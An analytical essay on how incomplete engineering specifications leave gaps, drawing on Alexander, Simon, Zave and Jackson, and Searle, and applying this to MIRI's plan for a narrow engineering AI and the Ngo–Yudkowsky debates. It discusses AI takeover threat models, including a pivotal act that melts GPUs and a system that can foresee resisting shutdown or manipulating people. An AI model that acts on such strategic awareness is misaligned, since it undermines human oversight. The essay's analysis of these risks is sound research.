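# Whether incomplete engineering specifications force a designer to work out how and why the artifact will be used

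## What a specification leaves open, and why it matters for narrow AI

An engineering specification is the client's explicit statement to the designer of what a design must achieve. No specification covers everything. The solver (the person, program or AI system that turns the specification into a design) has to decide the rest, because a finished object has a definite thickness, material and price even if the client didn't specify them. Engineers have always dealt with incomplete specifications, but over the past decade these have also become a point of dispute in AI safety, where some researchers hope for a system that solves engineering problems and understands little else. If completing a specification well requires understanding how, where and why people will use the product, that system may need much of the knowledge its builders meant to leave out.

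Suppose the whole specification for a wall bracket is "holds 20 kg". The load weighs about 196 newtons, but the designer can't calculate the pull on the screw because the client hasn't said how far from the wall the load will sit. If the bracket pivots on its lower edge and a single screw holds it 10 cm above that edge, the pull on the screw equals the weight times its distance from the wall, divided by 10 cm. The screw has to resist about 98 newtons with the load 5 cm out and about 590 with the load 30 cm out, yet a bracket built for either distance would meet the specification.

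The client has also not said whether the bracket goes indoors or outdoors, whether a washing machine will shake the wall, who might hang from it, how closely its holes must line up with those of a second bracket, or whether a lighter bracket is worth more money. Each of these omissions leaves gaps, a gap being anything that the specification leaves open and the finished design must settle. Gaps come in three kinds:

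- **Tolerances** say how far a quantity may stray from its intended value. The arm will sag a little under load and the holes will sit a little off centre, and someone has to decide how much is too much.
- **Tradeoffs** say how much of one good thing to give up for another. Steel is cheap and heavy, aluminium is lighter and dearer, and "holds 20 kg" does not rank them.
- **Edge cases** are situations at or past the border of what the specification describes. An 80 kg adult hanging from the end of the 30 cm arm pulls on the screw with some 2,350 newtons. Even the permitted 20 kg, if someone lets go of it all at once, briefly loads an elastic bracket about twice as hard as the same weight at rest.

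A single fact about the world can affect all three. Rain corrodes steel over the years, so an outdoor bracket needs a higher minimum thickness. Rain also makes a more expensive coating worth buying and, in a cold country, adds the weight of ice. Such facts about who will use the artifact, and how, where and why, make up its context of use.

Professional practice expects gaps. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* includes a requirements checklist that has reviewers ask whether each stated assumption is correct, whether the document lists all the performance margins, and whether the tolerances are sensible. A longer brief helps but does not remove the problem. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested AI language agents on 50 written briefs for topology optimization, in which a program computes where to put material within a given space to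 make a part as stiff as possible. These briefs were far more exact than the bracket's, giving axes, coordinates and the share of the volume that material may fill. The agent had to turn each one into a formal problem for the program to solve. Geometry tools raised one provider's score from 37 to 44 out of 50, counting correct refusals, but also increased the number of wrong problems that the agent delivered as finished.

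Those wrong problems passed the automatic checks. A rule can detect a load of zero or a part that nothing holds in place, but it cannot determine whether a washer that nobody mentioned should stay solid. Nor can a correct calculation recover a load direction that nobody stated. Yang and Wang write that the formal problem records "where a load acts but not why". They wrote the briefs and judged the results themselves, so the scores provide little evidence about working engineers, but the limit on checking does not depend on the scores. To mark an answer wrong, they had to compare it with a reference reading, where a reading is one way of filling all the gaps.

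Some tools now check for gaps in a specification before they draw anything. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) describes an agent that turns text into computer-aided design models. Its first stage looks for vague or conflicting dimensions, asks as few questions as it can, and ignores anything that would not affect generating the model. If a request gave every dimension of the bracket, the agent would presumably ask nothing at that stage, even though the bracket could still rust through or tear out of the plaster.

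### Five levels of context

Facts about use differ greatly in what it takes to know them, so it helps to sort them into five levels, from the wall outwards.

| Level of context | For the bracket |
|---|---|
| Physical conditions | Rain, frost, vibration, the material of the wall, years under load |
| Users and maintainers | Who mounts it and with what tools; whether anyone will ever retighten the screws |
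| Misuse, adversaries and institutions | A child swings on it; a thief pries it off to get the camera it carries; a building code or an insurer sets conditions |
| The client's purpose | Why the client wants 20 kg on that wall at all |
| Wider effects on the world | What follows if a factory makes ten million of them: the metal, the waste, the cameras all over town |

A designer can find the physical conditions in handbooks or measure them. To stop the thief, the designer has to think about someone with their own aims, who will look at the finished bracket and try something else. The client's purpose can change what should be built, since a client who only wants some boxes off a damp floor might do better with a pallet.

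How far up the levels a designer must go also depends on the product. The designer of a garden bracket has to consider the weather and perhaps the neighbour's children. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay that argues for research on AI that works without models of people, discusses a harder case, a mass transit system for a new city. People will ride it, so it is hard to see how anyone could even state the task without some model of people. The essay adds that even quite abstract tasks, such as puzzles, carry some information about whoever set them.

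### The plan behind the question

The question matters because of a plan for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI, in which people choose a decisive technology and an AI only solves the engineering problems. It would matter little if the AI were designing only simple parts such as brackets.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a nonprofit, set out a version of the plan in its fundraising appeal for that year. It argued that for the long-run future to go well, humanity would need a stable period in which to work out what it wants. Before that, the "acute risk period", the years in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, would have to end, which would take some new technology. MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology in time was to have AI automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks". It wanted the system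 to have only the capabilities needed for the job, because it expected each further capability to make the system harder to align with its makers' intentions.

The decisive step is usually called a pivotal act, a single action that would end the period in which someone could build a catastrophically dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, explained to the researcher Richard Ngo in 2021 why he thought one was needed. In the best case, he said, only a very few actors would have artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability) for between three months and two years, and one of them would have to use that time to stop the rest from destroying the world. He hoped such an actor could confine its AI to "engineering nanosystems", which he called lethally dangerous, but less so than modelling human psychology in detail.

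The plan calls for a system with enormous engineering ability and as little other ability as possible. A weak system would not be enough. In an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but that building one does not prevent a rival from ending the world six months later. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a division of labour in which people choose short-term goals that they expect to turn out well in the long term, and the AI carries out each bounded task. One variant would know a great deal about matter, perhaps enough to invent nanotechnology, but would model human minds barely or not at all.

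One reason *Thoughts on Human Models* gives for building an AI without a model of people is that humans can then evaluate its designs more reliably. Suppose human experts approve of an AI's proposal for a transit system. If the AI has no model of people, it cannot have shaped the proposal to suit the experts' blind spots, so their approval is better evidence that the trains will run well. The essay also warns that a system with an accurate model of people would need little change to become one that manipulates them.

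The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reserves "narrow AI" for systems that do one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. An AI that could engineer a decisive technology would have to do a much wider range of tasks. In the debate over the plan, "narrow AI" therefore has to mean, more loosely, a system whose builders intend its competence to stay within one technical domain, though it may not stay there. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) objects in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the usual contrast between AGI and narrow AI conflates the tasks a system can perform with the tasks it can learn. A system that has only ever done engineering might still be able to learn other tasks.

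The builders most want to leave out a strategic world model, an understanding of people, institutions and power good enough to plan around them. The best available definition is Carlsmith's, for what he calls "strategic awareness". A system that makes plans has it if the models it plans with represent fairly accurately what would follow from "gaining and maintaining different forms of power" over people and the world around them. As a rough test, the system could predict about as well as a human can what would happen if it had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, fails the test because its models cover only the game board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail it too, and adds that strategic awareness comes in degrees.

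He lists strategic awareness separately from planning and advanced capability. He counts engineering among the advanced capabilities, and his examples of planning include designing a component of a particle collider. In these terms, the hope for a narrow engineering AI is that it can have the design skill and the planning without the strategic awareness.

### Five claims

The worry that incomplete specifications will defeat this hope is really a chain of claims:

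1. Every specification has gaps.
2. Filling them well depends on facts about use.
3. The solver must work out those facts itself.
4. Doing so takes a strategic world model.
5. A system with such a model is no longer safely narrow.

The worry is justified only if all five claims are true. A person can accept any one of them and still deny the next, and people who have thought about the matter disagree mostly about how many to accept.

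Hardly anyone disputes that specifications of physical things have gaps. The plausible exceptions are in mathematics, where a checker can accept or reject a proof without any information about how it will be used. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if printing a machine-checkable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would turn to that research at once, but he knew of no such theorem.

It is easier to doubt that filling a specification's gaps requires knowing how the artifact will be used than to deny that the gaps exist. A bracket that holds 200 kg will withstand a washing machine or nearly anyone who hangs from it, so the designer need not know which it will carry. Overbuilding like this is not an option when weight or money is short. *Thoughts on Human Models* offers support for both sides, since it gives atomically precise manufacturing, alongside theorem proving, as an example of a well-specified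 task independent of people, but also holds that explicit specifications usually omit things people care about.

Or the facts may matter, but someone other than the solver supplies them. A client can write a fuller brief, a building standard can specify the load, and the engineer Eric Drexler has described AI engineering systems that would work from what people give them. Arbital considers it an advantage that a task-directed system can question its user before and during the work, assuming it recognises when a situation is ambiguous. That requires some knowledge of how the artifact might be used, since a solver that doesn't know about children won't ask whether any will swing on the bracket.

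If the solver does have to work out some of the context by itself, how much does it need? In the comments under the Arbital entry, one participant doubts that an AI could carry out instructions without being able to predict its user about as well as an AI that guesses what the user would ask for. The reply is that a cautious AI could plausibly make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society. That seems right for burritos, and for brackets in the rain. It is less clearly right for anything that has to survive determined opponents, as a pivotal act might, since plenty of people might want to stop it. Even there, a solver that knows thieves pry brackets off walls is still far from knowing what it could do with more computing power.

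The safety of the plan depends on the last claim. Under Carlsmith's definition, a system could have all the relevant knowledge and still not be strategically aware, as long as it never used that knowledge in making its own plans. Yudkowsky would put little trust in that possibility, since he argues in the MIRI essay that the best methods for solving the problems people want solved readily generalize to problems they would rather leave alone. He also holds that any system capable of a pivotal act will be capable of killing everyone, and will be safe only if its builders have successfully designed it not to. On that view, narrowness alone is not enough protection, and if a solver has to learn about people to do its job, its builders have to get more right in the rest of the design.

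## The view that every design decision depends on the use

Architects, software engineers and philosophers were arguing long before anyone proposed a narrow engineering AI that a statement of what people want never fully determines what they should get, and that the rest depends on knowing the situation in which they will use it. Some versions of this view cover every design decision, even the diameter of a screw, so that no choice is right or wrong until someone says what the artifact is for and where it will go. If that is correct, the first two of the five claims hold for all artifacts, and anyone who still hopes for a narrow engineering AI has to deny one of the other three.

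### Form and context

The architect Christopher Alexander gave the view its best-known statement in *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964). He divided every design problem into a form, which the designer can shape, and a context, which the designer must accept. Designing means getting the two to fit. "The form is the solution to the problem; the context defines the problem," he wrote, in a passage quoted in the online essay *Notes on “Notes on the Synthesis of Form”*. On this account, nobody can judge a bracket by itself, because the same bracket may suit a brick wall in a dry hallway and be useless on a garden shed.

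Alexander thought designers could rarely describe a good fit directly, because people notice when things go wrong. A kettle, for example, may be hard to lift when it is hot, or awkward to store. He called such failures misfits and treated good fit as the absence of all of them. But the list of possible misfits has no natural end, so a designer can keep adding to it and still miss one that makes the kettle unusable.

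In practice, Alexander settled for listing the misfits that seemed most likely to cause trouble. A summary on the website Nemo's Library (2009) explains that he represented fit by a finite set of yes-or-no variables, each zero when its misfit is absent. For the redesign of an Indian village of 600 people, he used 141 variables, including the protection of crops from insects, and traced about 1,400 interactions between them. So a designer can write a useful list, but on Alexander's account nobody can show that it is complete.

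Steadman, in *The Evolution of Designs* (1979), found a paradox in this procedure. To imagine a misfit, a designer needs a fairly clear idea of the form, yet Alexander wanted the form to emerge from the list of misfits. The objection is serious for Alexander's method, but it helps the broader view. If someone proposes making the arm of an outdoor bracket from hollow tube, it starts to matter whether rain can get inside and freeze. A client who wrote the brief before that proposal had no reason to mention it. A review on the forum LessWrong, *notes on notes on the synthesis of form*, gives the same reason for judging form and context together: the context is huge, and it is impractical to specify all its details before knowing the details of the form.

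### Knowledge that arrives during the work

Designers still manage, and Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI research, tried to explain how in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He wanted to know whether the programs of his day could handle problems that lack a definite structure. Designing a house is one such problem, because it lacks two of the features of a well-structured problem: a definite test for solutions and a known range of states and moves for the solver to search.

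The client tells the architect the size of the family and a budget. Further conversation still leaves the goals quite incomplete, but working on the design reminds the architect of other things to settle, such as the lot, the style and the type of frame, and each of these brings up more. For the heating, the architect remembers or looks up the requirement that the house stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside, and the rate at which the walls lose heat. The architect then has an ordinary calculation to do. The problem is well structured "in the small" but ill structured "in the large". Simon thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has formalized for a solver.

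Simon also noticed that this process can fail because some criteria may never come to mind, and the architect then cannot tell that they are missing. He observes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though Wright presumably did not design them to.

Simon's argument gives less support to claim 2, that filling gaps well depends on facts about use. He counts chess and the search for mathematical proofs as partly ill structured because the solver may bring in ideas that nobody listed at the start, yet a proof doesn't have to withstand weather or careless use. He shows that solvers need knowledge while they work, but it need not be knowledge of the use. In the heating example, the indoor temperature depends on who will live in the house, and the outdoor temperature depends on where the house stands. The rate of heat loss is a property of the wall and would be the same if the building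 were a grain store.

### The missing premise

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson express the dependence on use as a formula in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), a paper about software. The requirement, R, is what the client wants to be true in the world, and a brief such as "holds 20 kg" states part of it. They use "specification", S, in an unusual sense, only for a description of what the machine itself must do, in enough detail to build from. For the bracket, S is roughly the finished drawing. Domain knowledge, K, links the two and consists of facts about the surroundings that hold whatever anyone builds. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course notes, still gives these definitions.

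The central condition is written K, S ⊢ R, which means that K and S together prove R. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the full list of conditions for finishing the job. The customer must have accepted R as expressing everything they want, and someone must have checked that K is true. S may not constrain the surroundings, because the builder of a machine cannot control things like the weather. Someone must also prove that K and S yield R and that they do not contradict each other.

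The bracket shows why K is needed. Let R be that the bracket stays on the wall for ten years with its 20 kg load. Let S describe the earlier steel bracket with the 30 cm arm, including a plastic plug of a given size for its one screw. K includes the lever rule, which makes the pull on that screw three times the weight of the load. Suppose a brick wall holds this screw and plug against a pull of up to 1,000 newtons, and a plasterboard wall up to 200.

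| Domain knowledge K, besides the lever rule | Pull on the screw | Pull the wall resists | Does R follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick wall; people set the load down gently | 590 N | 1,000 N | Yes |
| Plasterboard wall; people set the load down gently | 590 N | 200 N | No |
| Brick wall; people let go of the load all at once | about 1,180 N | 1,000 N | No |
| Brick wall; an 80 kg adult hangs from the empty arm | about 2,350 N | 1,000 N | No |

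The drawing is the same in every row. A heavier screw and a bigger plug would hold in more rows, but no drawing can guarantee R on its own, because the drawing does not include the wall.

Without K in the formula, R would have to follow from S alone, and Jureta points out that designers could then write specifications without regard to the surroundings. K and S must also be consistent, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. If S puts the screw 6 cm deep into masonry that is only 4 cm deep according to K, the two together prove any claim, including that the bracket stays up. Even a valid proof doesn't guarantee R if K is false. An engineer who wrongly believes the wall is brick can prove R without a mistake, and the bracket can still fall.

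Zave later summed up the paper by writing that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing", not just the most important one. The idea has lasted. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, says that ensuring requirements are consistent, complete and feasible takes a thorough understanding of their constraints, limitations and risks.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives a fuller example, the software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants nobody to enter without paying, and wants anybody who has paid to be able to enter. Coins and entries need not alternate, because a teacher may want to pay for a whole class at once. The software can register a coin or a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect an entry, so Jackson and Zave had to write S in terms of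 coins, pushes and locks alone.

At the turnstile, each entry follows exactly one push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. If the software never lets pushes outnumber coins, entries can't outnumber coins either. The software also has to lock the barrier before anyone can make an unpaid push. Jackson and Zave found that hydraulic damping in the mechanism puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. S therefore allows the software up to 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier after the last paying visitor pushes.

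If the barrier were instead ready again after 400 milliseconds, software that waits 700 milliseconds before locking would still meet S, but a second visitor could enter without paying. A programmer might well write it that way, because waiting briefly in case another coin arrives makes the turnstile run more smoothly, and Jackson and Zave prefer software that does this.

The formula does not represent that preference. Software that locks at once and software that waits both satisfy K, S ⊢ R, and Jureta notes that under these conditions any specification that passes is as good as any other. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps and their Role in the Requirements Engineering* (2011) likewise finds that the formulation provides no information for defining criteria of comparison. The formula therefore tests whether a design is adequate but leaves out tradeoffs. A steel bracket and an aluminium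 one may both stay on the wall, and choosing between them requires knowing more about what the client values. If anything, Zave and Jackson understate how much a designer needs to know about the use.

### Whether more text could close the gap

The philosopher John Searle gave an argument that a client whose brief lacks K could never finish writing K down. In *Literal meaning*, Searle (1978) imagines ordering a hamburger in a restaurant, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard. In one version, the waiter brings it sealed in a cubic yard of clear plastic that would take a jackhammer to open. In another, the hamburger is a mile wide, and the staff knock down a wall to slide its edge into the room. Either hamburger could be medium rare, with ketchup and mustard, but Searle holds that neither fulfills the order, even though the customer spoke literally and left out nothing that any customer would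 have included.

He concludes that the literal meaning of a sentence generally applies only against a background of unstated assumptions, and he gives two reasons why a longer order would not remove the need for them. The assumptions are indefinite in number, so the customer would never know when to stop. Each sentence that spells one out also depends on further assumptions for its own literal meaning. If the client for the bracket adds "for indoor use", the designer can ask whether an unheated garage or a sauna counts. If the client adds "between 5 and 35 degrees", someone has to decide whether the range applies to the air in the room or to the wall above the radiator.

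Some philosophers reply that the sentence means the same thing everywhere, and that the customer's intention, rather than its meaning, rules out the plastic. On their account, the waiter did what the customer literally asked, but the customer still had nothing to eat. Designers don't need to settle this dispute, because either way they have to produce something the client can use.

The regress need not cause trouble in practice. Restaurants serve millions of hamburgers without difficulty because cooks and customers share nearly all of the background. A longer brief cannot remove the dependence on background, but it can rule out the misreadings that a competent solver might plausibly make. Those that remain may be as far-fetched as the mile-wide hamburger. A longer brief works better for a bracket than for a task whose purpose is vague, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede in *Thoughts on Human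 Models* that vague tasks are hard to specify without modelling people.

Text can close the gap almost entirely only if the brief becomes the design. A drawing that gives every dimension, material, finish and tolerance leaves the workshop very little to decide, but whoever chose those dimensions needed K to choose them well.

### Who has to hold the knowledge

That person need not be the solver. Under one of Jackson and Zave's rules, S may constrain only what the machine controls directly, so that the implementor "will not need to reason about environment properties". The turnstile's programmer learns that the barrier must lock within 760 milliseconds once the number of pushes equals the number of coins, but need not know about the hydraulic damping or that there is a zoo. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) makes the same division, with an engineer using expertise and domain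 knowledge to find K and S before the largely technical matter of implementing S.

Even deriving S takes little understanding of the world if someone else writes K. In the turnstile proof, a push is just a kind of event with certain timings and a certain place in a sequence, and the logic doesn't depend on what the visitors are. A program that understood nothing about zoos could do the proof using facts written down by a person who did. So one can accept everything Zave and Jackson argue and still deny claim 3, that the solver must work out the facts about use itself.

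In Simon's second example of design, people divide the knowledge in this way on a large scale. He quotes a 1923 account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and an assistant set the speed, range, guns and armour in general terms, and some fourteen departments helped settle the final details. Simon calls this a distributed memory. An engineer could presumably arrange the propeller shafts for a given speed without knowing which enemy the Sea Lords had in mind. Similarly, a workshop can rely on the default tolerance in a published standard because a committee has already thought about the use.

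The division was less clear towards the end, because the departments' requirements overlapped. The ship could not have the best of everything within its limits, so the departments met to find the compromises that would "least impair the value of the ship". Someone at those meetings had to know what made a battleship valuable. A client can sometimes reduce that knowledge to a figure. If the client will pay five dollars for every kilogram saved, a solver can choose between steel and aluminium without learning why weight matters. But the client must have foreseen the tradeoff to put a price on it.

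It is also hard to know in advance which facts to write down. Jackson and Zave went back to investigate the barrier's timing only when the derivation required a deadline, and someone preparing K beforehand might never have thought to measure it. Simon's own scheme includes a mechanism that monitors the state of the problem, recognises when stored information has become relevant, and interrupts the solver with it. In the Admiralty, the Director of Naval Construction did part of this job, and needed a good general knowledge of gunnery, torpedoes, signalling and much else to draw up a plan that the specialists would accept. A solver without that breadth needs someone to watch the design as it develops, or must at least notice when it lacks a figure. Noticing that a figure is missing can take much less knowledge than supplying it. For example, a program could detect that it needs the minimum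 time between pushes without knowing why people visit zoos.

Simon suggested that perhaps only the size of the knowledge base separates ill-structured problems from well-structured ones, and he expected AI to handle both with methods it already had. If he was right, a system needs only a large enough store of relevant facts and a way to retrieve them, not a special faculty for understanding use. People who want a narrow system could try to limit what goes into the store, but the same methods would work just as well on facts about people and institutions if the store included them.

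### How much of the world K must contain

K can be very small. For a bracket inside a locked cupboard, a few facts about the wall and how the owner sets down boxes may be enough. These facts belong to the first two levels of context, physical conditions and users. The adult hanging from the arm belongs to the third, misuse and adversaries. The formula applies to both cases, and a designer cannot use it to tell which one to expect.

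Jackson and Zave's turnstile example shows this. They define an entry as an event in which a visitor pushes the barrier fully home, so somebody who climbs over it has not entered, and their proof holds even if the zoo loses money to climbers. They also define a coin event as the insertion of a valid coin, which leaves the detection of fakes to the slot. These choices are reasonable in a small teaching example, since someone had already picked the turnstile before the software job began. Whether a real zoo should also leave adversaries out depends on how many people climb.

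They treat the client's purpose in a similar way. They ask whether the requirement is about a turnstile, admitting visitors, or the profits of the company that owns the zoo. If it is about profits, the developers might recommend free entry or selling the land. They therefore write down at the start which events the requirement concerns, and leave the requirement itself to the customer. A designer can always move the boundary of the problem outwards but doesn't have to, a freedom Alexander recognised in the case of the kettle. A designer who decides that a kettle is the wrong way to heat water may end up redesigning the house, while one who decides that the stove is at fault treats the kettle as part of the context.

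A defender of the broad view can correctly answer that drawing the boundary is a design decision, and that drawing it well requires knowledge of what lies outside it. A client who asks for a bracket when a pallet would do has drawn it badly, but that is the client's mistake. The solver has to make this decision only if the client provides a purpose instead of a brief. The plan for a narrow engineering AI is meant to avoid this by having people choose the technology.

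Adversaries are harder to describe in advance. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, K holds regardless of what the machine does. That works well enough for rain and hydraulic damping, but thieves adapt to the finished bracket. K can still describe them in conditional statements, such as that they will undo any screw they can reach, but whoever writes those statements has to foresee how people will respond to designs that do not exist yet. If nobody can do that, someone has to think about the adversaries while the design takes shape, and a person may find it hard to keep up with a fast enough solver.

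## The view that knowing the use brings back general capability

The programmer of the zoo turnstile could ignore the visitors because Jackson and Zave had already studied the barrier and reduced what they learned to a deadline. Critics of the plan for a narrow engineering AI doubt that people could do the same for a technology powerful enough to end the acute risk period. The solver might then have to work out the facts about use on its own (claim 3), and might need a strategic world model to do so (claim 4). Some critics go further than claim 5 and expect any system good enough for the job to be dangerous, even if the job doesn't require such a model.

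Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed much of this in two typed conversations in September 2021. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any one argument from them as his main one, because what he says in such conversations depends on what the other person finds hard to accept. His replies to Ngo are more about whether a very capable engineer can stay narrow than about how much it has to know about how the artifact will be used.

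### From theorems to minds

Ngo started with mathematics because it seemed the clearest case of hard thinking that needs no goals in the world. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach. It would memorise a huge number of proof patterns by practising against itself, then search very deeply, without grasping mathematics as abstractly as people do. He was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out.

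When Ngo moved on to scientific problems, Yudkowsky asked him to guess why these would be thornier. Ngo suggested that people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a program can check a formal proof. Yudkowsky agreed and added that science involves making up hypotheses about the real world, so the AI starts to model the real world. Much of science also involves devising experiments. The AI has to search for an experiment whose result depends on which hypothesis is true, and Yudkowsky counted this search as planning.

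An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider that others had built and run would not have to plan experiments. Yudkowsky called such work "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". Taken together, his replies give this order, from least to most dangerous:

| Kind of work | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Proving theorems for a program to check | Search, but no model of the physical world |
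| Analysing data that the system did not collect | Hypotheses about the real world |
| Designing nanosystems | A search for things that will have chosen physical effects |
| Writing AI code, or modelling human psychology in detail | Reasoning about minds |

Yudkowsky could think of no pivotal act that used only the abilities in the first two rows, so the dispute is about nanosystems. His usual example was to build self-replicating nanosystems that melt every graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip AI mostly runs on. He told Ngo he did not plan to do this and had chosen it to show how much power a pivotal act requires. Such nanosystems would need "tons and tons of alignment work" because they would work in the open world, with all its complicated details. He had an easier task in mind but would not name it.

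The table's order differs from that of the five levels of context. Designing a nanosystem that works inside a sealed vessel may require the solver to know only the physical conditions there, yet Yudkowsky would still rank its design above collider data. He was ranking the kinds of thinking involved, and a design can require difficult thinking about very few facts.

### Writing the facts down in advance

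Yudkowsky came closest to arguing for claim 3 when discussing rules. Ngo had suggested that a mind could have something like obedience as its goal as naturally as an outcome. Yudkowsky asked why, then, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer.

His own answer was that reality is complicated, so reaching even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour. Someone who distrusts a bureaucrat can write rules in advance for what the bureaucrat should do, but a rulebook that worked would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that". A general intelligence doesn't need the rulebook because it can look at the situation and work out what to do. Ngo agreed with this account of reality.

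The argument is weaker against the domain knowledge K in Zave and Jackson's formula, because K can contain laws as well as instructions. The lever rule fits on one line and covers every load at every distance from the wall, while a rulebook would need a separate entry for each combination. Yudkowsky compared rules with a mind that does all its own reasoning, but did not consider a solver that reasons from laws someone else has supplied. People can supply such laws for forces, heat and chemistry, but they have no law as short for predicting what a data centre's owner will do on hearing that someone wants to melt the chips.

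### Red cars and blue cars

Even if the builders gave the solver everything it needs to know about people, so that it never had to study them, Yudkowsky would still expect trouble. He explained why with a metaphor he also uses in the MIRI essay, in which a system that is very good at driving red cars can also drive blue ones. Gradient descent, the usual training method, gradually adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its results, and whatever patterns it finds for steering a red car will also steer a blue one. The builders can try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but it will still be able to.

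Ngo thought an AI might solve scientific problems with very little self-awareness, such as awareness that it was an AI in training. Yudkowsky replied that a system that drives red cars might never need to drive blue ones, but it would still be very close to doing so if its thinking ever turned to blue cars.

He accepted that someone could in principle build a red-car driver that was totally incapable of driving blue cars, but he thought the first one that gradient descent found would probably drive both. He then asked whether an AI could be good only at designing nanosystems, without being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. He answered, "Perhaps, but not by default", and he did not know how to do it.

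He cited humans as evidence that abilities come bundled. Humans have a brain region for vision but none for designing cars, yet they can design cars. Natural selection favoured ancestors who chipped good flint handaxes and schemed successfully against each other, and the same genes later turned out to be enough for building nuclear power plants.

This history gives less support to the worry about engineering AI than it seems to. By Yudkowsky's own account, much of the generality of human intelligence came from outwitting other humans. That required modelling them, and people could then use the same ability to model themselves. So in humans, skill with people helped to produce skill with machines. A narrow engineering AI would have to get from skill with machines to skill with people, without the competition that helped make human intelligence so general.

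The metaphor is also weak because a red car and a blue car differ only in paint, so a driver who can handle one already has every fact needed to drive the other. A system that designs molecules, by contrast, may have excellent methods and still not know what an election is. Its builders would have to keep it ignorant, but Yudkowsky observes in the MIRI essay that developers actually train their systems on terabytes of internet text. Drexler's proposal to control what a system knows separately from how well it learns starts from the same distinction between methods and facts.

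Experiment might settle one part of the exchange. Ngo asked what separates designing nanotechnology from protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 had become very good at protein folding without endangering its operators. Yudkowsky replied that this might be a crux. He said that perhaps people could safely use AlphaFold 3, which did not yet exist, if they could get from protein factories to nanofactories to ambitious nanomachines without meeting a different kind of problem, but he doubted that they could.

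However, he counted one kind of narrow engineer among the more plausible miracles that anyone could name in advance. It would combine a vast number of shallow patterns to design nanosystems competently, without ever learning generally enough to notice humans.

### What training does not reward

Ngo based his replies on the ideas that most of the abilities under discussion come in degrees, and that a system will lack an ability if having it gave no advantage in training.

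Ngo treated modelling the real world as a matter of degree, with a wide range from physics equations that hardly differ from mathematics problems to humans moving through the world in bodies. Experience of the world also varies, since a file of recent collider results is very different from the sights and sounds that reach a body. He treated causal impact as a matter of degree too, because good science requires much less of it than running a company does.

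Yudkowsky replied that the amount mattered less than the facilities needed to produce any of it. Someone who asks for a single mRNA vaccine in the 16th century, he said, is asking for nearly as much as someone who asks for a hundred million. Ngo answered that a system can have a little of the ability to reason about affecting the world, and that how much it has might depend on its training data. He did not expect Yudkowsky to agree.

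Ngo gave the example of an AI trained to run scientific experiments that last hours or days. It might be very good at finding patterns in the results, yet forget what it was doing if left running for a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky said that limiting how far back a system can look was a tactic he would use himself, though he did not think such tactics would together be enough for safety. He also recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had trained on sequences of roughly 380 tokens, or word fragments, and had then handled about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by this tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky said he would not have been surprised by a hundredfold one.

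Ngo argued more broadly that systems that answer questions and rarely interact with the physical world would lack many of the traits needed to pursue goals in it, because those traits would have helped them little in training. Builders of a narrow system could aim for this, but they would have to refrain from training it to pursue such goals. Developers have since deliberately trained agents for long tasks because customers pay for them, so no one can tell from the systems on the market what a system would be like without that training.

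Ngo also proposed measuring how much extra reward the nanosystem designer would earn by starting to model humans, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. Yudkowsky objected that humans did not get nuclear power by earning rewards for it. Ngo thought the comparison failed because the human genome is too small to pass on what parents know. Each generation has to learn everything again, which favours general learning, while a neural network keeps what it learned in training. Yudkowsky had already accepted this as a reason humans generalise so well.

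The two also disagreed about which way people's guesses are likely to err. Ngo argued that human brains have been optimised very little for science and a great deal for gaining power over others, so an Einstein-level scientist should be much easier to build than an Einstein-level conqueror. Yudkowsky agreed that this was broadly true, but warned that people overestimate the gap for as long as they don't understand what the two skills have in common. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make people lump separate abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any sentient being must both see and hear.

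Neither man had a theory detailed enough to estimate the size of either bias. Ngo's measure is more useful because it varies by task. A solver designing a bracket gains nothing from modelling people once it has a figure for the weight of the heaviest person likely to hang from the arm, but modelling them could help throughout the design of a device that people will try to defeat.

### A planner that only writes things down

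Yudkowsky tried several times to say what he thought chess, engineering and conquest have in common. In one version, a system uses one function to predict the result of each input and another to score that result, and searches for inputs that score highly. For the bracket, the inputs are drawings. The first function uses the lever rule and the strength of the wall to predict whether the screw will hold, and the second gives the highest score to the cheapest bracket that stays up.

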